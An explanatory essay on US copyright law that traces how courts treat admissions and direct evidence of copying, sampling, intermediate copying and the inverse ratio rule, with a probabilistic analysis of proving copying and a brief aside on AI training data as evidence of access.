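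Six years later, Cynthia Freeman actually admitted using Irena Narell's *Our City: The Jews of San Francisco* for the background of her novel *Illusions of Love*. Narell's book was an annotated history that cost $25 and sold fewer than 5,000 copies. Freeman's was a romance about a rich heir who rediscovers a former lover, and it sold about a million. Most of the disputed material appeared in 25 pages about the journey of the heir's great-grandfather to San Francisco.

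In *Narell v. Freeman* (1989), Narell's lawyer asked Freeman under oath whether some of the language in passages of her novel came from Narell's book *Our City*. The Ninth Circuit quoted her answers: "possibly, probably ... undoubtedly, possibly, I don't know ... of course". Narell argued that this was the rare case with direct evidence of copying. The court said Freeman's "halting admissions do not resolve the question", because Narell still had to show that Freeman took something protected by copyright.

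Freeman's borrowings came to a little over 300 words. She had repeated a few phrases exactly, including "staggering network", "cow path" and "hordes of gold seekers", but they were ordinary expressions that nobody could own. Her paraphrases mostly carried facts, such as why Jews left Europe, what the sea crossing was like and who came to a picnic. The judges contrasted these with another case, in which a biographer had paraphrased J. D. Salinger's remark that Wendell Willkie looked like a man who makes his wife keep a scrapbook for him. That biographer had changed the words but kept Salinger's joke. Freeman had taken nothing comparable, so she won without a trial.

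The opinion also stated that courts had found copying without a substantial similarity analysis "only when the defendant has engaged in virtual duplication of a plaintiff's entire work". Its examples included a video game, a computer program and a telephone directory. In the software example, programmers had followed orders to copy a rival's program.

The judges added that even in those cases, the dispute was over whether the copied material was protected. The directory shows why this matters, because two years later the Supreme Court held in *Feist* that such listings were not protected.

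The judges also upheld Freeman's fair use defence, although they counted her failure to credit Narell against her. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Narell v. Freeman* correctly gives the outcome as "Fair use found", but this could mislead readers into thinking the case depended on fair use. The finding that Freeman took no protected expression was enough to decide it.

### Koons's puppies and the *Seinfeld* quiz

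Jeff Koons's admissions hurt him more because he admitted what he took as well as where he got it. In 1980 the photographer Art Rogers took a picture of a smiling couple on a bench with their arms full of German shepherd puppies. He chose the light, the bench and the arrangement of the dogs, and later licensed the picture for a notecard. Koons bought the card, tore off the part with the copyright notice and sent the picture to a wood-carving studio in Italy.

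The Second Circuit quoted Koons's written instructions to the carvers in *Rogers v. Koons* (1992). He wrote that the work "must be just like photo" and told them to keep the man's slight lean and the woman's big smile, enlarge a nose that was too small, and vary the puppies' fur as in the photograph. He had the puppies painted blue and sold three copies of the sculpture for a total of $367,000.

The court upheld judgment for Rogers without a trial, partly because the undisputed direct evidence of copying was sufficient, and partly because Koons conceded access and the works were so alike that reasonable jurors could not disagree. Rogers's copyright covered the poses, expressions and lighting he had created, and Koons's notes told the carvers to reproduce them. The evidence therefore showed copying of protected expression, although the court's first reason, taken alone, seems to let an admission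 replace the similarity test. If Koons had asked only for a cheerful couple holding many puppies, he would have taken only the photograph's idea, even though he admitted using the photograph.

The remaining issue was fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Rogers v. Koons*, Koons said that the sculpture criticised both the photograph and the political and economic system that produced it. The court rejected this parody argument because it did not think the sculpture targeted the photograph at all.

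The admission in *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing Group* (1998) seemed less damaging, but the defendants still lost. Beth Golub had written *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. She took notes while watching the show and checked some episodes on tape. Nobody disputed that every correct answer came from the programme. One question asked what profession George pretends to have to impress a woman (marine biologist).

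Although the copying was undisputed, the Second Circuit still asked whether the book took enough protected expression. Judge John Walker, who had written *Altai*, applied the measures of quantity and quality from *Ringgold*. Only 41 questions or answers contained dialogue, and the book took little from any one episode. But it drew on 84 of the 86 episodes broadcast by then, and Walker treated the series as a single work because the book tested knowledge of the whole series. He found the usual test of "total concept and feel" unhelpful for comparing a quiz book with a television show.

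Carol Publishing's best argument was that the questions concerned facts. Walker answered that the writers had invented these facts. A question about where the crew filmed the show, or how long an episode took to shoot, would have been about a real fact, but George's false career as a marine biologist was expression. Golub's position differed from Freeman's because Adolph Sutro really had travelled to California, so a novelist could take his journey from a history book.

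The fair use defense also failed. Walker thought the book repackaged the show to entertain the same fans and occupied a market for spin-offs that belonged to Castle Rock, even though the company had shown little interest in publishing quiz books.

### *Range Road*: a jazz lounge and a broad sentence

Until this point, courts had still compared the works when a defendant admitted copying. The Ninth Circuit seemed to change that in a dispute over music at the Long Beach branch of Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles, which had a bar called the Sea Bird Jazz Lounge. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, spent seven years asking the company behind the chain to buy a licence. In 2008 it sent an investigator, Scott Greene, who heard a live band play four pieces associated with John Coltrane, including "My Favorite Things". He then heard four songs from a CD by the group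 Hiroshima and copied their titles from the CD case.

The publishers won $36,000 and about $163,000 in legal costs. The company appealed, arguing that the publishers had not proved substantial similarity between the music in the lounge and the copyrighted songs. In the Ninth Circuit's *Range Road Music, Inc. v. East Coast Foods, Inc.* (2012), Judge Richard Paez wrote that substantial similarity "is not an element of a claim of copyright infringement". He called it "irrelevant in a case like this one" and a "red herring".

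The company had offered no evidence to contradict Greene, but it had not admitted anything. The Ninth Circuit first issued the ruling in January as an unpublished disposition, which does not bind later courts. On 16 February, it granted the publishers' request to publish the ruling. Artists and authors have since cited it against AI companies.

Lawyers disagreed from the start about how far the ruling went. On a broad reading, the similarity test does not apply when there is direct proof of copying. Willamette University's law-school summary, *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods* (2012), comes close to this, reporting that eyewitness evidence of the performances was enough by itself. On a narrow reading, the exception covers only defendants who took the whole work. Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Clarifies That “Substantial Similarity” is not a Required Element* (2012) describes similarity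 as irrelevant where a defendant directly copied an entire work.

Paez's wording can support either reading. He called substantial similarity irrelevant because the publishers had "produced evidence that the public performances entailed direct copying", and he cited a treatise on eyewitness testimony, which concerns how a plaintiff proves copying, not how much the defendant took. That favours the broad reading. But in the previous sentence he explained that the doctrine helps courts when a work takes elements of an original "without reproducing it in toto". If that is the doctrine's purpose, the test still applies whenever a defendant copies only part of a work.

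The two earlier cases he cited also favour the narrow reading. In *Funky Films, Inc. v. Time Warner Entertainment Co* (2006), the creators of a screenplay about a family funeral home sued over HBO's series *Six Feet Under*. The Ninth Circuit wrote that, "absent evidence of direct copying", a plaintiff proves infringement through access and substantial similarity. The court was drawing on *Three Boys* (2000), the Michael Bolton case, where it had written "absent direct evidence of copying".

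Moving the word "direct" changed the meaning. Direct evidence is proof such as a confession or eyewitness testimony, while direct copying sounds like a kind of taking, such as reproducing a song from beginning to end. Under either wording, the sentence describes only what a plaintiff without such evidence must do, so it does not imply that a plaintiff with a confession can skip the question of how much the defendant took.

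*Funky Films* did not involve a confession either. HBO denied access, and the trial judge assumed it for the sake of argument. The appeals court ruled for HBO because the works shared little beyond the funeral home, the father's death and the returning son. It refused to let the plaintiffs collect more evidence of access, since that evidence could not make the works more similar. In a footnote, though, the court observed that conceding access had helped plaintiffs in earlier cases, under the inverse ratio rule that the Ninth Circuit then applied.

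Paez also relied on *Narell*, which had allowed courts to skip the similarity analysis "only" when a defendant virtually duplicated an entire work. He quoted the part about duplication but dropped "only", which made duplication read as one example of when courts could skip the analysis instead of the sole exception.

The broad reading also produces results that are hard to defend. It would have made Freeman liable for "cow path", although Paez cited her case with approval and a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit generally cannot overrule an earlier one. It is difficult to reconcile with *Feist*, where direct evidence of copying did not help the telephone company. *Mannion*, the New York photography ruling, counted inspiration as a form of actual copying, so a court that combined its definition with the broad reading would treat artists who honestly named their influences as infringers.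 *Mannion* avoided that result by also requiring substantial similarity.

The broad reading is harmless if Paez meant only similarity as evidence of copying, which Latman called probative similarity, because direct evidence of copying makes that unnecessary. But Paez's definition referred to original elements, which are relevant to improper appropriation, so he conflated proof of copying with proof of improper appropriation.

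The narrow reading is therefore the better one, and even it does not quite abolish the test. Someone who performs a whole protected song has taken enough by any measure, so the court has no need to compare the works. The result might have been different if the company had disputed the facts. Coltrane's 1961 recording of "My Favorite Things" lasts more than thirteen minutes, much of it improvised. If a witness had testified that the band in Long Beach played only a few notes of the tune before improvising, the court would have had to ask how much of the song the band used.

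### Sampling: when the copy is exact but tiny

Sampling, in which a musician puts part of an existing recording into a new one, shows more clearly than any of these cases that whether someone copied is a separate question from how much they copied. A sample comes from the recording itself, so the similarity cannot be a coincidence, but it may last less than a second. A recorded song usually involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the sound recording, and courts have treated them differently.

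*Newton v. Diamond* (2004) concerned the copyright in a composition, not a recording. The Beastie Boys had licensed a recording of James Newton's flute piece "Choir" and looped six seconds of it throughout "Pass the Mic", but they had no licence for the composition. In those six seconds, the composition consisted of three notes, C, D flat and C, sung over a held C on the flute. Nobody disputed the sampling. The Ninth Circuit wrote that "even where the fact of copying is conceded, no legal consequences will follow" unless the copying is substantial.

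The judges first had to set aside Newton's unusual technique of singing while playing. It gave the sample much of its distinctive sound, but it belonged to his performance, and the Beastie Boys had paid to use the recording of that performance. The three written notes were a small and unremarkable part of a piece lasting four and a half minutes. The judges found the use *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count as infringement, and Newton lost.

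The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, took the opposite approach to sound recordings in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005). The rap group N.W.A. had taken two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic recording, lowered the pitch and looped it in "100 Miles and Runnin'", which later appeared on a film soundtrack. The trial judge thought that even listeners who knew Funkadelic's music would not recognise the source. The appeals court advised musicians to "Get a license or do not sample." It held that because the film company did not dispute the sampling for the purposes of its motion, no inquiry into substantial similarity or *de minimis* copying was needed.

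This is the closest an American appeals court has come to treating an admission of copying as decisive. The court relied on section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, under which the owner of a sound recording cannot stop someone from imitating it, however closely, in a recording that consists "entirely" of newly performed sounds. The judges inferred that a recording containing any of the original sounds must infringe. They also thought the rule was fair because a producer who samples a record always knows he is taking something, whereas a songwriter can copy a tune unconsciously, as George Harrison was found to have done.

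The reasoning about knowledge is the weaker part. Freeman knew that she was taking "cow path" from Narell, but this made no difference because the phrase was trivial, whether or not she copied it deliberately. The inference from the statute is also flawed, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016).

The record company VMG Salsoul claimed that the producer Shep Pettibone had put a horn sound lasting 0.23 seconds into Madonna's "Vogue". Its evidence was testimony from Pettibone's former assistant, who said he was there when Pettibone told an engineer to do it. Judge Susan Graber accepted that a jury could believe him, citing *Range Road* on direct proof of copying. She still held that the sample was *de minimis*. An average listener would not recognise it, and VMG Salsoul's music expert had misidentified part of what Pettibone used.

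Graber explained that a provision allowing imitation does not determine how much of the original sounds someone must copy to infringe. Section 114(b) limits the owner's rights and does not enlarge them. She also cited the House committee report on the 1976 Act, which said that infringement occurs when somebody reproduces all or any "substantial portion" of the actual sounds. Her reading fits the statute better. Judge Barry Silverman dissented, comparing a sample to stolen property, which a thief must give back even if he took only a little. The comparison works only if the owner's property includes every fragment of the sound, which was the point in dispute.

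The Ninth Circuit knew it was creating a split between appeals courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken up the same problem under different rules in *Pelham*, a case about two seconds of a Kraftwerk recording. *Salsoul* is more directly useful for interpreting *Range Road*. Graber accepted the assistant's testimony about copying but still considered similarity, which would have been unnecessary if direct proof of copying had removed the similarity test. Even *Bridgeport* does not support removing the test for every kind of work, because the Sixth Circuit limited its rule to sound recordings and kept the usual test for compositions.

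### Whole copies that customers never see

The defendants in the cases above used what they copied in something they sold, showed or performed. Software companies have more often made intermediate copies, reproducing an entire work to study it and then selling something else. The leading case on this practice came from the Ninth Circuit, which had earlier refused to look at Durang's drafts.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console without accepting Sega's licence terms. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges and disassembled the games' code, translating the numbers the machine runs into instructions a programmer can read. They printed out the code, looked for what the three games had in common, and experimented with changes to see which parts the console needed. They then wrote a manual describing those requirements, which the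 employees who prepared it said contained none of Sega's code. Accolade's programmers used the manual to write their own games.

The Ninth Circuit rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copies could not infringe if the final games were not substantially similar to Sega's. The statute gives the owner control over reproduction and makes no exception for intermediate copies. Accolade had reproduced complete programs, so the copies infringed unless a defence applied. This reasoning also limits *See v. Durang*. A borrowed scene that is cut from the final script cannot make that script infringe, but the draft itself might infringe if it reproduced enough of someone else's play.

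Accolade won on fair use. The console's requirements were functional, so copyright did not protect them, but nobody could discover them by looking at a cartridge. If the law forbade disassembly, Sega could use its copyright in the code to control ideas it did not own. The court held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach the unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Copying whole programs counted only slightly against Accolade, because the games it released contained just 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code, in programs of at least half a million bytes.

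In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the court applied the same reasoning to a more direct competitor. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. To build it, its engineers extracted the basic control program from a PlayStation and copied it repeatedly while testing their own version. Connectix admitted this copying, but the product it sold contained none of Sony's code.

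Sony argued that Connectix's engineers had made more copies than they needed. The Ninth Circuit did not want fair use to depend on whether engineers had chosen the most efficient method, because it thought such a rule would only make them waste effort. It also accepted that Sony might sell fewer consoles, reasoning that a new platform for the same games is legitimate competition and that copyright in a control program does not give Sony a monopoly over machines that play them. Connectix would have won without a fair use analysis if the court had only tested the finished product for similarity, and would have lost if the court had considered only the admitted copies.

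*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) involved the same kind of copying on a much larger scale. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking the owners of those still in copyright. Users could search the text and see how often a word appeared, along with up to three "snippets" of about an eighth of a page each. Scanning an entire book clearly reproduces it, so the Second Circuit decided the case on fair use.

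Judge Pierre Leval held that Google was justified in copying whole books because a search tool that covered only part of a book would not work properly. The tool gave people information about books, such as whether they mentioned a subject, and did not replace reading them. Leval gave more weight to how much the public could see than to how much Google had copied. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, and the authors' researchers, after a good deal of work, could recover at most 16 per cent of a book, in scattered pieces.

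Leval gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography might give the year, 1921, and the student might then not get the book. The author would lose a reader, but only because the snippet supplied a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. Leval said the case tested the boundaries of fair use, and he would have decided it differently if the snippets had shown enough of the text to substitute for the book.

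In all three cases, the admission established that the defendant had made a complete copy. The comparison of finished products became part of the fair use analysis, where the defendant, not the plaintiff, has the burden of proof.

| Case | What the admission or other evidence proved | What it left open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *See v. Durang* | Nothing; See hoped that drafts would show copying | Whether the finished play took protected expression | Durang won |
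| *Narell* | Freeman used the book and took some of its language | Whether that language was protected | Freeman won |
| *Rogers v. Koons* | Koons ordered a close copy of the photograph's details | Fair use | Rogers won |
| *Castle Rock* | The quiz took its answers from *Seinfeld* | Whether it took enough protected expression; fair use | Castle Rock won |
| *Range Road* | The lounge hosted performances of eight songs (uncontradicted testimony, no admission) | Whether the company was responsible for them | Publishers won |
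| *Funky Films* | Nothing; the trial judge assumed access | Whether the series took protected expression | HBO won |
| *Newton* | The Beastie Boys sampled the recording | Whether three notes were a substantial part of the composition | Beastie Boys won |
| *Bridgeport* | The song contained a sample of the recording | Only defences such as fair use | Film company lost its early win |
| *VMG Salsoul* | A jury could find that Pettibone used the horn sound (testimony, no admission) | Whether the sample was more than trivial | Madonna and Pettibone won |
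| *Sega* | Accolade copied whole programs to study them | Fair use | Accolade defeated the injunction |
| *Connectix* | Connectix copied Sony's control program repeatedly | Fair use | Connectix defeated the injunction |
| *Authors Guild* | Google scanned whole books | Fair use, including how much text users could see | Google won |

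## 2000 to 2022: How similarity works as evidence, and how people judge it

When a defendant denies copying, how much a similarity proves depends on how often it would occur without copying. The arithmetic is simple, though judges rarely put numbers on it, and it explains the trouble the Ninth Circuit had for more than forty years with the inverse ratio rule, which let strong evidence of access make up for weak similarity.

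### The odds that somebody copied

Suppose the watchman in "Night Feed" carries the dead lion's meat in a cello case. Some years later, a radio play features a lighthouse keeper who still takes food to a dead dog, and he also carries the food in a cello case. The story's author sues, and the playwright denies having read the story.

The playwright subscribed to the magazine that published "Night Feed" but says she seldom opened it. Suppose that, before anyone compares the two works, this evidence makes it 20 per cent likely that she used the story, or odds of 1 to 4.

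The next step is to estimate how much likelier the cello case is if she copied than if she did not. Perhaps one in four playwrights who borrowed from the story would keep the cello case, while only one in 200 who had never come across the story would think of it. The cello case is then 50 times likelier if she copied. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio. Multiplying the old odds of a quarter by 50 gives odds of 12.5 to 1 that she copied, or a probability of about 93 per cent.

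Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 playwrights in her position, 200 used the story, and 50 of those kept the cello case. The other 800 worked independently, and four of them also thought of a cello case. That makes 54 plays with a cello case, of which 50 are copies.

The starting odds depend on the evidence of access, and the ratio depends on the likeness. This table gives the resulting probability of copying for three playwrights and three kinds of likeness.

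| Evidence of access | Starting odds | Likeness 2 times likelier under copying | 50 times likelier | 100,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She edited the magazine | 1 to 1 | 67% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| She subscribed to it | 1 to 4 | 33% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| No known connection | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 5% | 99% |

In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which means odds better than even. By that standard, a vague resemblance would be enough for the editor to lose on actual copying, though it proves almost nothing against a stranger. The last column corresponds to striking similarity, which Judge Frank accepted in place of separate evidence of access.

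If the playwright admits that she took the cello case from the story, the calculation is unnecessary. But neither the admission nor the 93 per cent bears on improper appropriation, and one cello case is probably not enough protected expression to infringe.

In real cases, nobody knows the numbers. In music trials, the plaintiff's expert often testifies that two songs are too alike for the second writer to have worked independently. In *Of Bass Notes and Base Rates* (2023), Tushnet and Chris Buccafusco called this argument "mathematically illiterate", because experts have no evidence of how likely it is that a song so similar to an earlier one arose without copying. The number of existing songs makes the problem worse. Anyone who searches a million songs for a resemblance that one independent song in 10,000 would share should expect to find about a hundred matches. An expert could truthfully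 call each match rare, even though all of them could be coincidences.

When the Isley Brothers' publisher sued Michael Bolton, his lawyers showed that the Copyright Office had registered 129 songs called "Love Is a Wonderful Thing", 85 of them before 1964, so the shared title was weak evidence of copying. But Bolton's own expert conceded that he had not found the Isley Brothers' combination of elements in any earlier song. That made the combination better evidence than the title, although one expert's search is a rough measure of its rarity.

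Combining similarities can also mislead. If two similarities are each 50 times more likely with copying than without it, together they are 2,500 times more likely only if they are independent. A lonely watchman and a night-time setting are not independent, because a writer who chooses one will often choose the other.

### What access can make up for

The table contains a version of the inverse ratio rule. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) proved that this version holds under a few natural assumptions.

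In the proof, the probability of copying is the product of two numbers. The first is the probability that the defendant copied, given that she had access and that the works are similar to a certain degree. The second is the probability that she had access, given that similarity and any other evidence. Chiba-Okabe assumes that copying is impossible without access, that greater similarity never lowers either number, and that stronger evidence of access never lowers the second. So if a given degree of similarity is enough to prove copying when the evidence of access is weak, it is also enough when that evidence is stronger.

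For example, if the first number is 0.6 and the second is 0.7, the probability of copying is 42 per cent and the plaintiff loses on that point. Better evidence of access might raise the second number to 0.9, which makes the probability 54 per cent, and the plaintiff wins without any more similarity. But if the resemblance is so faint that the first number is only 0.4, the probability is 40 per cent even when access is certain, so access can make up for only some of the missing similarity.

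Chiba-Okabe also assumes that evidence of access matters only because it shows whether access occurred, but judges would reasonably consider how recent and close the access was. A playwright who read "Night Feed" once, ten years ago, and one who had it open on her desk both certainly had access, but the second is more likely to have used it. A judge can allow for that by choosing different starting odds, as in the table.

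More importantly, the proof covers only actual copying. Chiba-Okabe treats substantial similarity as something a judge or jury can determine by comparing the works, so evidence of access does not change its probability. He writes that applying the inverse ratio rule to improper appropriation "lacks clear justification", but the Ninth Circuit had repeatedly applied it that way.

### From *Krofft* to "Stairway to Heaven"

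When Judge Carter applied the rule against McDonald's in 1977, he admitted that nobody could quantify it, and he did not say whether it lowered the similarity needed to prove copying or to prove improper appropriation. The Second Circuit had already rejected the rule in 1961, reasoning that, taken to its logical end, it would let a plaintiff who proved access win without showing any similarity.

In *Three Boys*, the Ninth Circuit repeated the rule but applied it in only one direction. Strong evidence of access reduced the similarity a plaintiff needed, but weak evidence did not increase it. This helped the Isley Brothers' publisher, whose evidence of access the judges called weak. As a rule about actual copying, this cannot be right, because weaker evidence of access lowers the starting odds of copying, and the similarity then has to be stronger evidence to reach the same probability.

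Two years later, in *Metcalf v. Bochco*, the defendants did not dispute access to the plaintiffs' work, and the Ninth Circuit said it could easily infer that many generic similarities resulted from copying. That inference may be sound, but it proves only actual copying. A defendant may use generic elements even if it copied them.

In her motion for summary judgment, and for that motion only, Mariah Carey conceded that she had a high degree of access to the song she was accused of copying. Seth Swirsky and Warryn Campbell had written that song, "One of Those Love Songs", which the group Xscape released in 1998. They claimed that Carey's "Thank God I Found You", released the next year, copied its chorus. The two albums shared a producer, a mastering engineer and a distributor, and a former member of Xscape had co-written another song on Carey's album.

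In the Ninth Circuit's *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004), Judge William Canby wrote that this concession lowered the plaintiffs' burden of proving substantial similarity, and he sent the case back for a jury to decide. He did not explain how much less similarity they needed, or whether they would have lost without the concession. Most of his reasons concerned the expert evidence. The trial judge had compared the choruses note by note, and Canby thought the judge should also have considered how key, harmony, rhythm and tempo worked together.

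The plaintiffs' expert, the musicologist Robert Walser, acknowledged that the lyrics and verse melodies clearly differed, and that the fourth bars of the two choruses were "dramatically different". But he thought the choruses had the same basic shape, and he called it a "suspicious coincidence" that both were in B-flat. How strongly a shared key suggests copying depends on how common that key is. If composers used the twelve major keys equally often, one in twelve independently written songs would be in B-flat. Even if every copyist kept the original key, a match would be only twelve times more likely with copying than without it.

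Carey's side argued that the first bar of Swirsky's chorus was closer to "For He's a Jolly Good Fellow" than to Carey's song. Canby did not accept that this proved the bar was commonplace, because the folk song belonged to another genre and a phrase is not common just because it appears in two songs. The comparison was still relevant to actual copying, because it suggested that two writers could come up with similar sequences of notes without knowing each other's work.

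In 2018, a panel of the Ninth Circuit limited the inverse ratio rule to proof of copying and said that it worked in both directions. This version is close to the one Chiba-Okabe later proved. The same year, in the dispute over the song "Blurred Lines", the court defended the rule against a dissenting judge, then reissued its opinion without any reference to it.

The court resolved the matter in a case about the opening of Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". Michael Skidmore, who represented the estate of the guitarist Randy Wolfe, claimed that it copied Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". At trial, Led Zeppelin's guitarist Jimmy Page admitted owning the album that contained "Taurus" but denied knowing the piece. The jury found that Page and the singer Robert Plant had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not similar in their original elements, so Skidmore lost. He appealed, partly because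 the trial judge had refused to tell the jury about the inverse ratio rule.

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit abolished the inverse ratio rule and upheld the verdict. Judge Margaret McKeown pointed out that the rule does not appear in the copyright statute and that the court had applied it inconsistently for decades. She blamed much of the confusion on the court's use of "substantial similarity" for both actual copying and improper appropriation. She also objected that the rule interfered with the ordinary burden of proof and that it absurdly implied a defendant with complete access could be liable without any similarity between the works.

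McKeown also objected on practical grounds that so many works are on YouTube, Netflix and Spotify that a plaintiff might prove access by showing that a work was available on demand. The rule would then favour the owners of the most popular works, such as the television comedy *The Office*, although copyright law does not give popular works stronger protection.

These objections are decisive for improper appropriation. If two songs share only a descending scale, it makes no difference whether the second composer owned the first song's album. The objections are less persuasive against a rule about actual copying, because a hit is more likely to have reached the defendant than an unpublished song, and a judge who takes that into account gives the hit no extra protection. McKeown did not forbid this inference, writing that access could still be circumstantial evidence of copying but "in no way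 can prove substantial similarity." Juries can therefore still reason as in the table without a special instruction, which might lead them to use the access evidence when comparing protected expression.

The judges unanimously rejected the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020). The Second, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already declined to adopt it, which left only the Sixth Circuit endorsing it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Skidmore's appeal, the law firm CLL reported.

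A developer's admission that it trained on a work proves access, but after *Skidmore* it does not reduce the similarity a plaintiff must show in an output. If the developer does not disclose its training data, the plaintiff may have to use a similar output as evidence of access. Chiba-Okabe considers how that argument would change under a safeguard that the computer scientists Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed in 2023. Under it, training on a particular work could raise the probability of any given output by no more than a small factor.

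If the factor is 1.1 and other evidence makes it 20 per cent likely that the developer used "Night Feed", an output can raise that probability to only about 22 per cent, however closely it resembles the story. Chiba-Okabe finds this ethically questionable because it could help a developer hide what it trained on. Once the developer admits using the story, the safeguard no longer helps it contest access. The safeguard also does not settle improper appropriation, because a particular output can be similar to the story even if similar outputs are rare overall.

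### How courts decide whether anybody copied

Courts have often skipped the comparison that reasoning depends on. In *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test*, Asay (2022) reviewed a random sample of 1,005 federal court opinions from 1978 to 2020, which he estimated to be about a third of those on the legal database Westlaw. In 807 of them, the court ruled on actual copying.

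In slightly more than half of those 807 opinions, the court decided actual copying on access alone. In terms of the table, these courts used only the starting odds and did not consider the similarity. Courts assessed any kind of similarity as evidence of copying in only about a quarter of the opinions, and applied Latman's probative similarity in only about a tenth. The Ninth Circuit raises the overall figure for access alone, since courts there relied solely on access in 65 per cent of these opinions, but courts elsewhere still did so in 47 per cent.

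In the cases Asay studied, plaintiffs won on actual copying about 76 per cent of the time, but won slightly fewer than half of the cases overall. He concludes that courts mostly treat actual copying as a formality before they consider improper appropriation. He objects that if access alone were enough, Disney could prove copying against almost anyone, because its works are widely available. He also found judges treating signs of copying as evidence of improper appropriation, which could make a defendant liable for taking unprotected material.

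His figures suggest that admissions are less unusual than judges tend to assume. Courts relied on a defendant's admission in 8 per cent of the opinions that decided actual copying, and on direct evidence, including admissions, in just over 17 per cent.

The count covers only written opinions, so it leaves out disputes that settled and jury verdicts that produced no opinion. Many courts recited "access and substantial similarity" as the test for copying, then discussed similarity only in relation to protected elements. Asay counted that discussion under improper appropriation. This fits the legal distinction, but some of those judges may have thought they were deciding both copying and improper appropriation.

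### What people see after learning about the copying

In principle, proof of actual copying should not affect the later comparison of the two works. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) tested whether people can judge similarity without being influenced by such proof. The 152 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. The instructions told them to consider only the works themselves.

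The researchers told one randomly chosen group to assume that the creator of the later image had copied the earlier one, and the other group to assume that that creator had not known about it. The average rating was 4.61 in the group told to assume copying and 4.28 in the other. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009).

The effect varied widely between images. The average rose from 3.51 to 4.20 for one pair of rugs, but did not rise for a pair based on the painting *American Gothic*. Only two of the eight pairs, both of them rugs, showed a statistically significant difference on their own, and the overall result was weaker without them (p = 0.068). The *Iowa Law Review* refused to print all the images because it feared a copyright claim, over the researchers' strong objections.

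Every group in the study was told how the later image came about, so the study cannot show whether news of copying made the images seem more alike, news of independent creation made them seem less alike, or both. The practical risk for a defendant considering admitting use is similar either way, because the jury will know about the copying when it compares the works, and that knowledge may make them look more alike.

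In a second experiment, 493 people rated the similarity of a single pair of photographs from 1 to 10. This time the instructions explained that their answers bore on legal liability. Everyone knew that the later photograph was a copy. Some read that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the picture, while others read that it had taken ten minutes. The average rating was 7.21 in the two-month group and 6.71 in the ten-minute group, and 28.7 per cent of the first group gave a 9 or 10, compared with 20.1 per cent of the second. Other participants read either that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60 per cent or that it had no effect on sales, and this made no difference to their ratings.

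In *Feist*, the Supreme Court ruled that an author's labour does not earn copyright protection, but these results suggest that it can still influence the people who apply the law. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's, because Balganesh and colleagues dropped the questions about sales after seeing that they had no effect, and used the money saved to recruit more people for the comparison of effort. Choosing a sample size after looking at some of the results can make a chance difference seem more reliable than it is.

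Neither experiment asked people to decide whether the works were substantially similar in the legal sense. The participants worked quickly and alone, without lawyers or expert witnesses. A difference of a few tenths of a point might change the result in a close case, but would probably not matter when two works have almost nothing in common.

Balganesh and his co-authors offer two explanations. People who know that a work was copied may look harder for similarities, or they may disapprove of copying and want the copier to lose. The second explanation fits the results on effort better, since everyone in that experiment knew that the later photograph was a copy.

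### Lay listeners and decided cases

Few jurors can read a score, which complicates music cases. If the plaintiff owns only the composition, a recording gives jurors a voice, instruments and a tempo that they are supposed to ignore. Jamie Lund, a law professor, tested whether listeners could ignore such features, using two pairs of songs from real cases. One pair was Mariah Carey's song and the Xscape song from *Swirsky*. Lund randomly assigned people to hear the two compositions either in similar performances, with the same tempo, key, instruments and style, or in contrasting performances.

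Legally, both groups were judging the same compositions, so their answers should have been about the same. But according to the Jotwell review of Lund's study, 86 per cent of those who heard similar performances found the songs substantially similar, while 85 per cent of those who heard different performances found they were not.

The second pair came from *Gaste v. Kaiserman*, in which a jury had found that the ballad "Feelings" infringed a French song, "Pour Toi". According to *Music Copyright Project*, a web page about the experiment, the performances affected people's answers here too, but less strikingly. This may be because the two melodies are so close that a change of style cannot hide the resemblance.

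Lund found that the way someone plays a song can outweigh the composition in listeners' judgments. The study does not show how often this has changed a verdict, since real jurors hear experts and deliberate. It does support the trial judge in *Skidmore*, who kept the recordings of "Taurus" from the jury because they contained features that the registered sheet music did not. This only partly solved the problem, because the jury heard the sheet music as Skidmore's guitarist interpreted it, and a different player might have made it sound more or less like "Stairway to Heaven".

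Another approach is to compare people's judgments with court decisions. One research team collected judgments from 51 people on 40 music cases from 1915 to 2018, in seven jurisdictions including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Participants considered the disputed songs as full recordings, as melodies alone or as printed lyrics. The team expected judgments based on melodies alone to match the courts' decisions most closely, because judges have traditionally emphasised melody, but they did not.

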